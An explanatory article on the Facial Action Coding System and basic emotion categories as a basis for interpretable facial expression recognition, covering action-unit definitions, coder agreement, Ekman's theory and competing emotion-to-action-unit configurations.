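# Facial Action Units and Basic Emotion Categories as a Basis for Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition

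## Facial expression recognition and the idea of a readable intermediate step

In facial expression recognition (FER), software assigns an expression or emotion label to an image or video of a face. Given a photograph of a smiling woman, one program might return only "happiness, 0.93", while another might add "AU6 and AU12 present". These codes come from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual that numbers the visible movements of the face, called action units (AUs). AU6 is the cheek raiser, and AU12 is the lip corner puller.

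Both outputs give the same label, but the longer one also gives a reader something to check in the photograph, such as whether the cheeks are raised. If they aren't, the reader has found a specific mistake and may be able to guess its cause, such as a shadow under the eye. With only the score, a reader can do little except agree or disagree. The 0.93 is the classifier's score for that label on a scale from 0 to 1, but a reader could easily mistake it for a 93% chance that the woman is happy.

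*Facial-R1* (2025), which presents a model that gives written reasons for the emotion it identifies, includes a real example of this. A face was annotated with AU6, AU12 and AU25 (parted lips). A general-purpose Qwen model labeled it neutral, on the ground that the mouth was at rest and showed no smile. The Facial-R1 model cited the raised cheeks and labeled it happiness. Anyone looking at the photograph can quickly reject the Qwen label because the stated reason is false. It is much harder to know whether the raised cheeks led the Facial-R1 model to its label, and the photograph can't show this.

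### What a classifier learns, and from whom

An FER classifier is now usually a neural network. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides such image classifiers into a feature extractor, which turns the pixels into a list of numbers, and a classifier head, which turns the numbers into a label. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Developers supply a large collection of labelled faces, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels reasonably well, so what the network learns depends heavily on what the labels record.

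Emotion labels mostly record how an observer interpreted the face. For *EmoNet-Face* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic faces, annotators use a slider that runs up to 7 to rate how well each emotion describes what the person "seems to be feeling". They do this after about ten seconds of calm breathing and are advised to trust their gut. For *EmoGenie* (2026), which covers pictures from text-to-image generators, annotators choose the emotion that the visible expression conveys from anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral.

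The labels record perceived emotion, which is the emotion observers attribute to a face, rather than felt emotion, which is what the person in the picture experiences. This is fairly clear from generated faces, whose labels are usable even though there is no person to feel anything.

Observers also disagree with one another. For *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of videos in which people made expressions in response to emojis, 1,242 participants from a North American university chose the labels that best described each video, or "None". Their agreement on the best label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.305, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A different set of labels might have given a different figure. But the participants were mostly about twenty years old and came from the same university, so their diversity doesn't easily explain the disagreement.

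When developers report that a facial expression recognition (FER) classifier is 90% accurate, they usually mean that its output matched the annotators' labels 90% of the time. That can be a good result, but it measures how well the classifier matches what people see in faces.

### Putting names in the middle

Wan and colleagues use "interpretability" to cover methods for making a model's internal logic and outputs understandable to people. Some of these methods analyse a model after training ("post-hoc"), while others build understandable parts into the model from the start. The explanations take several forms, and the choice of form matters for faces. A heat map, for example, colours the regions of the image that most influenced the result. It can show that the mouth was important, but not whether the lip corners went up or down, or whether the lips parted.

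A concept-based explanation names the property behind a classification. A concept is a property that people already have a word for and could check for themselves, such as the hooked bill that helps a birdwatcher identify a hawk. Software that uses intermediate concepts first turns the image into a short list of such properties, then works out the classification from that list. For faces, action units are the obvious candidates. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, call them the natural vocabulary for explaining an emotion label.

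An older argument for the same middle layer was more about reuse than explanation. In *Machine Analysis of Facial Expressions*, Pantic and Bartlett pointed out that a few dozen units combine into thousands of expressions, and that the same codes can be used to judge emotion, pain, puzzlement or depression. A developer with a good unit detector would not have to collect a new database and train a new system from raw pixels for every new question. They compared this with speech recognition, where engineers had settled on using detectors for phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) together with features learned directly from the audio. They left open whether a layer like FACS gives the best recognition. It might not, because a vocabulary that people can read may not contain everything a classifier could use.

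It also matters whether the model uses action units to compute the label or only adds them to the output afterward. In a concept bottleneck model, the label depends only on the predicted concepts, in this case action units. In another common design, the network can use any information in the image to choose the label, and a separate component then generates a sentence about action units. Both designs can produce the same output, such as "happiness, 0.93; AU6 and AU12 present".

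### Describing a movement and inferring an emotion

Psychologists distinguish sign judgment, which describes the surface of a behaviour, from message judgment, which infers what underlies it. "AU12 present" is a sign judgment, and "happiness" is a message judgment. Pantic and Bartlett use these terms in their account of the software, with a furrowed brow as their example. The sign judgment records that the eyebrows moved down and closer together, while a message judgment might be "anger". The sign judgment is correct whether the person is angry or trying to read small print. IEEE's *Action units* makes the same division, treating the unit as a record of what the face did and leaving any conclusion about emotion, pain or intent to a later stage.

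It is easy to mix inferences about emotion into descriptions of facial movement. *SketchXplain* (2026), a system that uses sketches to explain image classifiers to lay users, introduces action units as specific muscle movements "to express emotions". Some action units do sometimes express emotions, but AU12 is defined only as pulling up the lip corners, which a person can do without expressing an emotion.

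*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) recommends that scientists describe facial movements with words like "smile" and "scowl", and keep "expression of happiness" for cases where strong evidence ties the movement to the emotion. European law makes nearly the same distinction. The EU AI Act's *Recital 18* defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. It excludes the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, unless the detection is used to infer emotions. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the example that establishing that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. On that reading, a program that printed only "AU6 and AU12 present", for no further purpose, would fall outside the definition, but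 it would fall within it if it also reported as fact that the woman was happy.

### Three links between a photograph and a feeling

To get from the picture to the woman's state of mind, someone has to make three separate steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. From image to action units. Are the cheeks raised and the lip corners pulled in this photograph? A trained FACS coder can check.
2. From action units to an emotion label. Does AU6 together with AU12 warrant the label "happiness"? If the label stands for perceived emotion, the thing to check is what observers call such a face.
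3. From the label to what the person feels. Is she happy? That takes evidence from outside the picture, such as her own account or some knowledge of what had just happened to her.

An explanation can be sound at one of these links and fail at another. Suppose the woman is a shop assistant at the end of a long shift. The software detects both units correctly, and nearly everyone who sees the photograph would call her happy, but she is impatient for the shop to close. The explanation then fails only at the link from label to feeling. If a man frowns over a crossword, the software may correctly report AU4, the brow lowerer, but label him angry when people who see the picture say he is concentrating. That explanation fails at the link from movement to label.

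A system can also give the correct label for a partly wrong reason. If a detector has learned from faces in which raised cheeks (AU6) and pulled lip corners (AU12) nearly always occur together, it may report AU6 largely because of how the mouth looks. The label "happiness" may still be correct, even though the explanation includes a cheek movement that the person never made.

Going from an expression label to a feeling, such as from a smile to happiness, is what Barrett and colleagues call reverse inference, and it is easy to get wrong. It depends on how probable happiness is given a smile, which can be very different from how probable a smile is given happiness. In an invented example, a shop assistant is happy in 100 out of 1,000 moments of her week and smiles in 80 of those 100. She also smiles in 400 of the other 900 because there are customers in front of her. Although she smiles in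 80% of her happy moments, she is happy in only 80 of her 480 smiling moments, or one in six.

So the movement must occur when the emotion is present (reliability) and not occur when it is absent (specificity). Barrett and colleagues add that both must hold across situations and populations, and that there must be independent grounds for thinking the emotion was present, a point that studies almost never address.

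Commercial descriptions have tended not to distinguish between the three links. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found Microsoft claiming that its Emotion API could detect what a person was feeling from video of their face, using eight categories that included neutral. Customers could not tell from this description which link the company had tested.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The three links concern the face and the person. Whether the explanation is true of the program is a further question.

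A network trained on many happy faces with visible teeth may learn to label almost any face that shows teeth as "happiness", even one grimacing in pain. If a developer then adds a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, it might explain the label for a smiling woman with "AU6 and AU12 present". An expert would agree that both movements are in the photograph. This explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it isn't faithful. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually drove the output, which here would be "visible teeth". Most readers would want to know that the network relied on visible teeth, because they would think that a poor reason for calling someone happy.

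Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between a plausible explanation, which looks right to people, and a faithful one, which reflects the model's actual reasoning. They wrote about software that processes language, and argued that confusing the two properties is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They also rule out testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because that measures plausibility. People could only judge faithfulness if they already understood the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

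Explanations can improve users' decisions without reflecting how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted and would do better at their task, even though those words were chosen at random.

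A more promising test is to remove a unit that the explanation cites, such as AU6, and see whether the prediction changes. Huynh and colleagues build this test into their model's training. The prediction must change when a unit that counts as a cause of the label is switched off, and must stay the same when an irrelevant unit is. The network that relies on teeth would fail this test, because it would still predict "happiness" if the cheeks in the picture were lowered and the teeth left showing.

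Jacovi and Goldberg would test every design for faithfulness, including models that their makers describe as interpretable by construction. That seems right for a concept bottleneck too, since a score labeled "AU6" could be responding to teeth. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a yes or no, because every explanation is an approximation that loses something.

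A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the face. If a detector mistakes a shadow for a raised cheek and the label depends on that detection, "AU6 present" accurately describes how the program reached the label, even though the woman's cheek isn't raised.

### Ekman, Friesen and the route into computer science

Paul Ekman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Francisco, published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) with his long-time collaborator Wallace Friesen in 1978. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Paul Ekman*, a collection of memories from people who worked with him, his former student Erika Rosenberg recalls that the two men avoided even the word "smile" and described the anatomical movements instead.

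Ekman was also a leading proponent of the view that a small set of basic emotions have characteristic facial expressions, which people everywhere display and recognise. Computer scientists could take both a vocabulary for facial movements and a list of emotions from his work. Many took only the list. Pantic and Bartlett noted that most analysers up to that point tried to recognise a handful of emotions, such as happiness and anger. The step from AU6 and AU12 to "happiness" is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence, but perhaps it was easy to treat it as part of the measuring instrument because the vocabulary and the list came from the same laboratory.

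The movement codes also had a practical advantage, because they gave engineers a defined target that did not depend on first deciding what a bored or confused student's face looks like. Coding by hand was also very slow. According to IEEE, one minute of video can take a trained coder an hour or more. Pantic and Bartlett report that the first attempts to code action units automatically came from Bartlett's group in 1996 and from Pantic's and Lien's groups in 1998.

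## How action units are defined and scored

Before FACS, Ekman and Friesen scored faces with the Facial Affect Scoring Technique (FAST), which they published with the psychologist Silvan Tomkins in 1971. Ekman had developed it for cross-cultural studies of display rules, the conventions about which feelings people may show in company. About a year later, an anthropologist, Wade Seaford, made a facial movement that FAST did not include. Ekman writes in *The History of the Facial Action Coding System (FACS)* that he was "devastated" because he couldn't tell how many other movements they had missed. He and Friesen couldn't find the gaps by reading their list of movements, but the face has a limited number of muscles, so they decided, rather reluctantly, to work through those.

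Anatomy textbooks were of little help to Ekman and Friesen, because they were based on dissections and showed where each muscle lay but not how its contraction changed a living face. The French neurologist Duchenne de Boulogne was a better guide. In 1862 he had published photographs of patients whose facial muscles he stimulated with electricity, but he covered only some pairs of muscles and almost no larger groups. So Ekman and Friesen sat in front of cameras, tried to contract each muscle separately, and wrote down how the face changed. In the few cases where they weren't sure which muscle Ekman was moving, he had a needle inserted into his face to stimulate individual muscles. They defined a little more than 40 action units, then catalogued over 300 pairs and went on to combinations of up to six.

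Accounts differ on how much Ekman and Friesen owed to the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. *Facial action coding*, a note to Barrett's book on emotion, describes Hjortsjö's 1969 coding system as the one that later became FACS. Ekman remembers hearing of Hjortsjö about halfway through the work, visiting him in Lund, and finding that he had used the same method of contracting muscles voluntarily and photographing the results. In Ekman's view, Hjortsjö's book corroborated their findings but was incomplete and was not meant as a measuring tool. Paul Ekman Group, which sells the manual, gives Hjortsjö more credit than Ekman does. Its *Facial Action Coding System* describes his work as important groundwork on which Ekman and Friesen built. It seems safe to say that Hjortsjö published the anatomical approach first, and that Ekman and Friesen turned it into a system that other people could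 be trained to score with.

They revised the 1978 manual in 2002 with Joseph Hager. The current version has 527 pages, and a guide for investigators has another 197. Some techniques have changed since 1978, and the Paul Ekman Group says coders should use only the 2002 manual.

### What counts as one unit

Ekman and Friesen searched for facial movements one muscle at a time, but they gave a movement its own action unit number if a coder could tell it apart from other movements by sight. An action unit need not correspond to a single muscle.

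The frontalis, the muscle that covers the forehead, has two action units. Its inner part can contract without the outer part, raising only the inner corners of the eyebrows. This looks different from a rise of the outer brow, so coders score the inner part as AU1 and the outer part as AU2, as Frank, Perona and Yacoob explain in *Automatic Extraction of Facial Action Codes*.

AU4, the brow lowerer, is the opposite case. Clark, Kessinger and colleagues (2020), in *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of research on how people react to consumer products, list three muscles for this one unit. Frank and colleagues give the nose wrinkler, AU9, as their example of three muscles acting together, but Clark and colleagues list only one muscle for it. In the same list, a single ring of muscle around the mouth, the orbicularis oris, is responsible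 for five different units. AU25, parted lips, can happen in three ways, one of which is a muscle relaxing, so a coder who writes "AU25" records that the lips are apart but not what parted them.

According to the *CMU Final Report* (2001), which describes early software for FACS coding, FACS has 44 action units. Thirty correspond to specific muscles, and the anatomical basis of the other 14 is unspecified.

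Under this rule, FACS coders also do not score muscle contractions that are too faint to see, even if electrodes on the skin can detect their electrical activity.

The fifteen units below are among the most common in research on emotion. The muscles given for each unit come from Clark and colleagues' list, and the descriptions of AU1, AU2, AU4, AU5 and AU7 follow the scoring criteria in UCSD's *FACS Visual Reference*.

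| Unit | Name | Muscle | What a coder sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU1 | Inner brow raiser | Frontalis, inner part | Inner corners of the brows rise; the centre of the forehead wrinkles |
| AU2 | Outer brow raiser | Frontalis, outer part | Outer brows rise and change shape; the fold above the eye stretches |
| AU4 | Brow lowerer | Depressor glabellae, depressor supercilii, corrugator supercilii | Brows move down, together, or both |
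| AU5 | Upper lid raiser | Levator palpebrae superioris, superior tarsal muscle | Upper lid rises and exposes more of the iris, or white above it |
| AU6 | Cheek raiser | Orbicularis oculi, outer ring | Cheeks lift, the eye opening narrows, crow's feet appear |
| AU7 | Lid tightener | Orbicularis oculi, eyelid part | Lower lid rises and the eye opening narrows |
| AU9 | Nose wrinkler | Levator labii superioris alaeque nasi | Skin wrinkles along the sides and root of the nose |
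| AU10 | Upper lip raiser | Levator labii superioris | Upper lip rises, most of all in its middle part |
| AU12 | Lip corner puller | Zygomaticus major | Lip corners move up and back |
| AU15 | Lip corner depressor | Depressor anguli oris | Lip corners move down |
| AU17 | Chin raiser | Mentalis | Chin skin bunches and pushes the lower lip up |
| AU20 | Lip stretcher | Risorius with platysma | Lips stretch sideways |
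| AU23 | Lip tightener | Orbicularis oris | Lips tighten and look thinner |
| AU25 | Lips part | Depressor labii inferioris, or relaxed mentalis, or orbicularis oris | Lips come apart |
| AU26 | Jaw drop | Masseter, temporalis and internal pterygoid, relaxed | Jaw falls and the teeth separate |

### Intensity, timing and side

Coders add a letter for intensity after the number: A for a trace, B for slight, C for marked, D for severe and E for maximum. The manual defines what each letter requires for each unit. For AU5, suppose a woman's upper lid covers the top of her iris at rest. According to UCSD's criteria, the coder scores 5B if the lid rises until almost the whole iris shows, with no more than a hairline of white above it. If slightly more white shows, the score is 5C. For 5E, she must raise the lid as high as she can and appear to stare.

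The criteria for AU4 are a little different. A score of 4B requires only that the brows move slightly down or slightly together. A score of 4C requires both movements, and at least one must be marked. So a higher letter can mean a stronger movement, more signs of it, or both.

The letters A to E form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them. A researcher who converts them to the numbers 1 to 5 and takes an average assumes that the step from trace to slight is as large as the step from severe to maximum, and the criteria give no reason to think so. Scores are also hard to compare between people, because 5E depends on how far a person can raise the lid. One person's 5E might be a smaller movement than another person's 5D.

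In a complete scoring, coders also note when each unit begins to appear (onset), when it reaches its peak and how long it stays there (apex), and when it fades and disappears (offset). Units seldom appear alone, and Ekman describes three to five overlapping in time, which together give the impression of an expression. Some studies use a lighter procedure called event coding. According to Frank and colleagues, coders using it don't score a unit again unless its intensity has changed by more than two grades.

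R or L before the AU number means that only the right or left side of the face moved, and A means that both sides moved but one moved more. After the number, A means trace intensity, so R12A is a trace of AU12 on the right side only. A12C is a marked pull on both lip corners that is stronger on one side.

### When units combine

In many combinations, each action unit changes the face much as it would alone. For example, when a person pulls up the lip corners (AU12) and parts the lips (AU25), the coder sees both changes.

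AU1 and AU4 don't behave like this. Alone, AU1 raises the inner corners of the brows, and AU4 pulls the brows down and together. When both act at once, the inner corners move up and toward each other, so the brows slant. A coder who had learned AU4 only as "lowered brows" would miss it here, because the brows aren't low. Cases like this are why the manual includes so many pairs and triples.

One unit can also hide another. AU7 narrows the eye by raising the lower lid, but according to UCSD's criteria, so do several other movements, including lowered brows, a wrinkled nose and raised cheeks. AU6 in particular makes AU7 hard to see, and a coder may need to watch the movement to tell whether AU7 has been added. A strong AU12 can also narrow the eye, and the coder will probably then score AU6 as well. So when a program reports AU6 and AU12 for a broad grin, the two codes may not be independent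 evidence, even if a human expert would have scored both.

### Coding one face

Suppose a coder has a few seconds of video in which a man looks up from his desk. (The clip is invented, but the grades follow UCSD's criteria.)

1. She finds a frame where his face is at rest. His forehead is smooth, and his upper lids cover the top of each iris.
2. She plays the clip at normal speed, then frame by frame, and keeps switching between the two.
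3. She looks at the brows. The inner corners rise markedly and the centre of the forehead wrinkles slightly. With both signs present and one of them marked, she scores 1C. The outer brows rise only slightly and slightly stretch the fold above the eye, which is 2B. The brows don't draw together at all, so there is no AU4.
4. She looks at the eyes. The upper lids rise until the whole iris shows with a hairline of white above it, so she scores 5B. The lower lids stay where they were, which rules out AU7.
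5. She looks at the mouth. The jaw drops (AU26) and the lips part (AU25). She writes down both, since a jaw can drop behind closed lips.
6. She times each unit. The video runs at 30 frames a second. AU1 begins at frame 40, peaks at frame 52, starts to fade at frame 70 and is gone by frame 95. That gives 0.4 seconds of onset, 0.6 seconds at the apex and a little over 0.8 seconds of offset.

The coder records the peak of the movement as 1C+2B+5B+25+26, with the grades for the mouth still to add. She doesn't write down that the man looks surprised, though many people would say he does.

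### How closely coders agree

Now suppose that a second coder watches the same clip and scores 1+2+5+26. He has taken the parted lips as part of the jaw drop and left out AU25. The usual FACS measure of coder agreement is

agreement = 2 × (number of units both coders scored) ÷ (total number of units scored by the two coders).

The first coder scored five units and the second scored four, with four in common, so their agreement is 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 4), or 0.89. Engineers call this calculation the F1 score.

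The FACS measure leaves out units that neither coder scored. Any one face shows only a few of the 44 units, so counting the unscored ones as agreement would give high scores even to coders who rarely agree on what they see. If one coder wrote 1+2 and the other wrote 12+25, they would score 91% because both left out the same 40 units, whereas the FACS measure gives them 0.

This measure ignores intensity and timing, so coders who write 12B and 12D count as agreeing perfectly. It also doesn't correct for chance agreement. If nearly everyone in a set of videos is talking, two coders could write "AU25" every time without looking and agree on it almost always. Many researchers therefore report kappa instead, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

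Paul Ekman Group estimates that coders need 50 to 100 hours of self-study to score well, while Ekman's own estimate is 75 to 100. Certification requires passing a video exam with 34 questions. Frank and colleagues put the required agreement at 80%, whereas *FaceReader*, a validation paper from Noldus, which sells facial coding software, gives a pass mark of 0.70. Students may consult a list of the units as they score. Paul Ekman Group advises anyone hiring a coder to look for experience beyond the exam, since coding real-life footage reliably takes practice.

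More than twenty years after the manual came out, researchers still knew little about how well coders agreed on individual units. Sayette, Cohn and colleagues (2001), in *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*, tested this on spontaneous behaviour from three laboratory studies. Participants smelled odours, went through social stress, or encountered cues that made them crave nicotine, and two certified coders scored the videos independently. Overall, agreement was good to excellent on which units occurred, how intense they were and when they happened. This is fairly strong support for FACS as a measuring tool, because spontaneous movements tend to be fainter and messier than posed ones. Agreement may still be weak for some units. Coders probably agree less on AU7, which other movements can hide, and on movements so faint that they could be scored as either a trace or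 absent.

Frank and colleagues report 80% agreement between FACS coders in a harder setting, using event coding. The recordings came from an experiment by Frank and Ekman in which an interrogator questioned 20 young men about whether they had taken $50 from a briefcase. The men expected blasts of loud noise if the interrogator disbelieved them. If the 80% comes from the usual FACS measure, one code in five had no counterpart in the other coder's record. That level of agreement is good enough for many purposes, but a program can't be expected to match human codes perfectly when two experts don't agree on them.

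Estimates of coding time vary. Ekman estimates 50 to 60 minutes for each minute of video, while Rosenberg, in *FACS Background*, gives an average of 100 minutes. Frank and colleagues allow up to two hours if the coder includes head and eye movements. At Rosenberg's rate, one minute of video from each of the 20 men would take a coder about 33 hours, as it would a second coder. EMFACS, which applies FACS only to movements thought to bear on emotion, saves time, but its coders may find it harder to agree because they must first agree on which moments to code.

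### What the codes leave out

An action unit is a change in the face, so a coder has to know how the face looked before. Under UCSD's criteria, a permanent crease between the brows counts toward AU4 only if it deepens. The forehead lines that help coders identify AU1 may never appear in a child. In people with deep-set eyes, and in some Asian faces, no white may show above the iris however far the upper lid rises, so the coder has to judge by how much wider the eye has opened.

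Scoring action units is harder from a single photograph, which is what much FER software receives. UCSD's criteria require stronger evidence when the coder hasn't seen the movement happen. On video, a slight lift of the inner brows is enough to score 1B, but in a still picture the lift must be marked or the forehead must show wrinkles as well. A coder could therefore score AU1 in a video and correctly leave it out for a frame taken from the same video. Without a second picture of the person at rest, the coder also can't be sure whether the brows have been lowered or are naturally low.

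FACS also covers only movement. Clark and colleagues point out that it excludes blushing, sweating, tears and subtle changes in muscle tone.

FACS codes contain no emotion terms. Rosenberg, who trains FACS coders, prefers to call a group of simultaneous movements a "facial event" rather than an expression, because she thinks most facial behaviour probably expresses no inner state. Researchers who infer emotions from the codes often don't check the inference. Clark and colleagues found 55 studies that used FACS to investigate emotional responses to consumer products, including films. In 53% of them, the researchers did not check the inferred emotions against any other measure, even by asking participants how they felt.

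## The basic emotion categories, the faces assigned to them, and rival theories

The belief that particular feelings come with particular faces is much older than FACS. In 1872 Charles Darwin argued that people everywhere share the same chief expressions, and ninety years later Silvan Tomkins revived the idea. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) describes Tomkins's view that there are nine universal emotions, each with an innate "affect program" deep in the brain. A triggered program sets off a pattern of bodily responses that includes a characteristic face. Two psychologists whom Tomkins advised, Ekman and Carroll Izard, then looked for evidence that people in different cultures recognise these faces.

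As Ekman recalls in *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), he used to think that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough to tell emotions apart, and that people learn from their culture what a facial expression means. Cross-cultural studies, some in isolated communities in New Guinea, changed his mind on both points. He and Friesen settled on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

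An emotion qualified for this list only if it had its own facial expression. Ekman and Friesen (1986), in *A New Pan-Cultural Facial Expression of Emotion*, point out that irritable people make angry faces and depressed patients make sad and fearful ones, so irritability and depression don't qualify. Izard had also proposed interest and shame. Ekman objected that the interest face might show only visual attention, and that the person in the shame photograph was looking away from the camera. He and Friesen had also watched hundreds of hours of film from two preliterate cultures without noticing any further expressions, though Ekman calls this "only an impression". The list of six therefore includes only emotions for which these researchers thought they had found a face, and leaves out much of what people feel.

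Contempt came later. Most writers had treated it as a kind of disgust. Ekman and Friesen suspected that it was learned and culture-specific, because nobody had seen it in other primates, children show it late, and some of the proposed contempt faces were one-sided, whereas all the known universal expressions used both sides of the face. They showed students in ten countries three candidate expressions: one lip corner tightened and slightly raised, both corners tightened and raised, and a raised upper lip. Three quarters of the students chose "contempt" for the one-sided face, far more than for the other two. This was the opposite of what Ekman and Friesen had predicted, and they added contempt to the list.

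The Paul Ekman Group now counts seven universal emotions, but acknowledges that some scientists still don't treat contempt as a separate one. Ekman wrote in 1992 that the evidence for a unique facial expression was weaker for contempt and surprise than for the other five.

### What Ekman meant by "basic"

Ekman calls emotions such as fear and anger "basic" because he holds that they are separate states, not points on a scale, and that they evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss. He doesn't mean that other emotions are mixtures of the basic ones.

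He lists nine characteristics of a basic emotion. Three of them tell one emotion from another: a distinctive universal signal, a distinctive physiology, and a distinctive kind of event that sets it off. The rest help to separate emotions from moods, attitudes and other states:

- Other primates show something similar.
- The face and the body's other responses change together.
- The emotion starts quickly, sometimes within a fraction of a second.
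- It usually lasts seconds rather than hours.
- It can follow from an automatic appraisal, meaning a judgment of the situation that takes no deliberate thought.
- It is unbidden, so people feel that it happens to them.

Only one of the nine characteristics is about the signal, and Ekman says that the signal need not be facial. He also doesn't treat any of the nine as essential. For example, he and his colleagues had found no distinctive pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system (which controls heart rate and sweating) for surprise or enjoyment. He still counted both as basic emotions, reasoning that neither calls for a particular action, so the body has nothing specific to prepare for. That may be right, but a theory that can drop a characteristic this easily is hard to refute. Dropping characteristics also makes the theory depend heavily on evidence from the face, which Ekman considered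 the strongest evidence for separate emotions.

Each basic emotion can have many facial expressions. Ekman thinks of a basic emotion as a family with a theme and variations, and he and Friesen described more than 60 anger expressions. He writes that in all of them the brows are lowered and drawn together (AU4), the upper lids are raised (AU5) and the lips are tightened (AU23). The other movements depend on factors such as what provoked the anger and whether the person is controlling or faking it.

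Positive emotions have the reverse problem, because Ekman found only one signal for amusement, relief, pride and contentment, although they feel quite different. That signal is the Duchenne smile, which combines AU6 and AU12. He suggests that these emotions might belong to a single enjoyment family if research finds that they also share a physiology and a kind of cause. So even under Ekman's theory, detecting AU6 and AU12 together supports inferring a positive emotion, but not which one.

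Ekman's lists of basic emotions grew over time. In 1992 he named awe, embarrassment, excitement, guilt, interest and shame as candidates. By 1999 he expected fifteen emotions to qualify, including relief, satisfaction and pride in achievement, but no longer surprise. Some of the additions fit poorly into a system of facial movements. Ekman thought the signal for embarrassment might be a blush, which FACS doesn't cover. He also mentioned work by the psychologist Dacher Keltner suggesting that the signal is a sequence of face and head movements, which a single photograph can't show.

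### Display rules

Suppose an airline clerk tells a man that his flight is cancelled. He is angry, but he smiles at her because he learned long ago that adults don't scowl at service staff. Ekman and Friesen (1969) call such a habit a display rule. In their account, people may exaggerate an expression, tone it down, keep their face blank, or cover one expression with another, as this man does. The rules vary between cultures and roles. Display rules allow the theory to hold that anger has a universal face even though angry people often look quite different from one another.

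Display rules surely exist, but they make the theory harder to test. If the man scowls, the scowl counts as evidence for the theory, and if he smiles, a display rule explains why. To avoid this, a researcher has to say beforehand when a rule will apply. She might predict that the man will scowl once he thinks nobody can see him, and then film him alone. Ekman also suggests that a face might stay still because a feeling may have to reach a certain strength before it shows, and that this threshold may differ between people. He expected measurements of the brain areas that control the face to show distinctive activity even when the face stays still.

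Software could mistake this man's smile, like the tired shop assistant's, for a sign of happiness. Ekman (1999), in *Facial expressions*, partly addresses this problem by distinguishing several kinds of smile, only one of which goes with enjoyment. If the man's polite smile lacks AU6, a program could withhold the happiness label. But it would have to detect AU6 correctly, which can be difficult even for a human coder when AU12 is strong.

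### How emotions were joined to action units

The FACS manual describes movements without naming emotions, so Ekman and Friesen used tables in its companion volume, the Investigator's Guide, to list the combinations of action units they thought went with each emotion. They based these predictions on earlier theories and findings, and to some extent on intuition. A set of action units that a theory assigns to an emotion is called a predicted configuration.

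EMFACS, short for Emotion FACS, builds these predictions into the coding procedure. The coder scans a video for core combinations that researchers have linked to emotions, and scores only the events that contain one. The Paul Ekman Group stresses that the result is still a set of FACS codes, which someone must then interpret as emotions. But the theory has already influenced which events were scored, because if an angry woman makes a face that isn't among the core combinations, the coder leaves it out. EMFACS is therefore a poor way to find out whether angry people usually make the predicted face, although a reasonable way to find examples of that face quickly.

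Software can also use the same tables as rules. In *Do Deepfakes Adequately Display Emotions?*, López-Gil, Gil and García (2022) examined whether face-swapped videos of celebrities keep the emotions of the originals. They used the program OpenFace to detect action units in more than two million video frames, then applied rules from the Investigator's Guide to turn the units into six emotions. They counted a face with no emotion-related units as neutral. The method is easy to inspect because anyone can look up which rule produced a label. But the rules came from a table of hypotheses, and the study did not test whether the celebrities felt the emotions assigned to them.

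### Which configuration?

Researchers have published many such tables, and the tables differ. In *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) list seven of them and test how well each predicts the labels that people choose. Two of the seven come from a 2018 study by Cordaro and colleagues. One is a traditional reference configuration, and the other is what they call an international core pattern, based on how Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean and American participants responded with face and body to short emotional statements.

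The table below compares the two. The overlap column uses the formula for measuring agreement between FACS coders. Where the core pattern allows either AU26 or AU27 (a mouth stretched wide open), the calculation uses AU26.

| Emotion | Reference configuration | International core pattern | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4+5+7+23 | 4+7 | 0.67 |
| Disgust | 9+15+16 | 4+6+7+9+10+25+26 | 0.20 |
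| Fear | 1+2+4+5+20+25+26 | 1+2+5+7+25+26 | 0.77 |
| Happiness | 6+12 | 6+7+12+16+25+26 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 1+4+15 | 4+43 | 0.40 |
| Surprise | 1+2+5+26 | 1+2+5+25+26 | 0.89 |

(AU16 pulls the lower lip down, and AU43 is closed eyes.)

For anger, the two sets share AU4 and AU7. One set has four units and the other has two, so their overlap is 2 × 2 ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67. This is just below the 0.70 agreement needed to pass the FACS exam. For disgust, the sets share only the wrinkled nose.

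For sadness, Snoek and colleagues give the reference configuration as 1+4+5, but the table here uses 1+4+15, following a very similar set in Fugate and Franco's (2021) study of emoji faces, *Implications for Emotion*. The 5 (widened eyes) may well be a slip for 15 (turned-down lip corners).

Snoek and colleagues' comparison doesn't include contempt. *Images of Compound Affect (IsCA)* (2021), a collection of reference photographs, shows contempt with AU14, the dimpler, on only one side of the face. Fugate and Franco's table also includes a version with AU12.

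Other pairs differ more. Snoek and colleagues use a later translation of Darwin's descriptions into action units, which gives 4+5+24+38 for anger (lowered brows, raised upper lids, pressed lips and flared nostrils). A 2014 model by Jack and colleagues shares none of these units. It has 9+10+16+22 (a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip, a lowered lower lip and lips pushed forward like a funnel). One reason may be that Jack and colleagues worked from the movements that observers associate with each emotion, whereas Darwin was describing what angry people do. A face can be easy to recognise as angry but rare among angry people, so the two kinds of list need not match.

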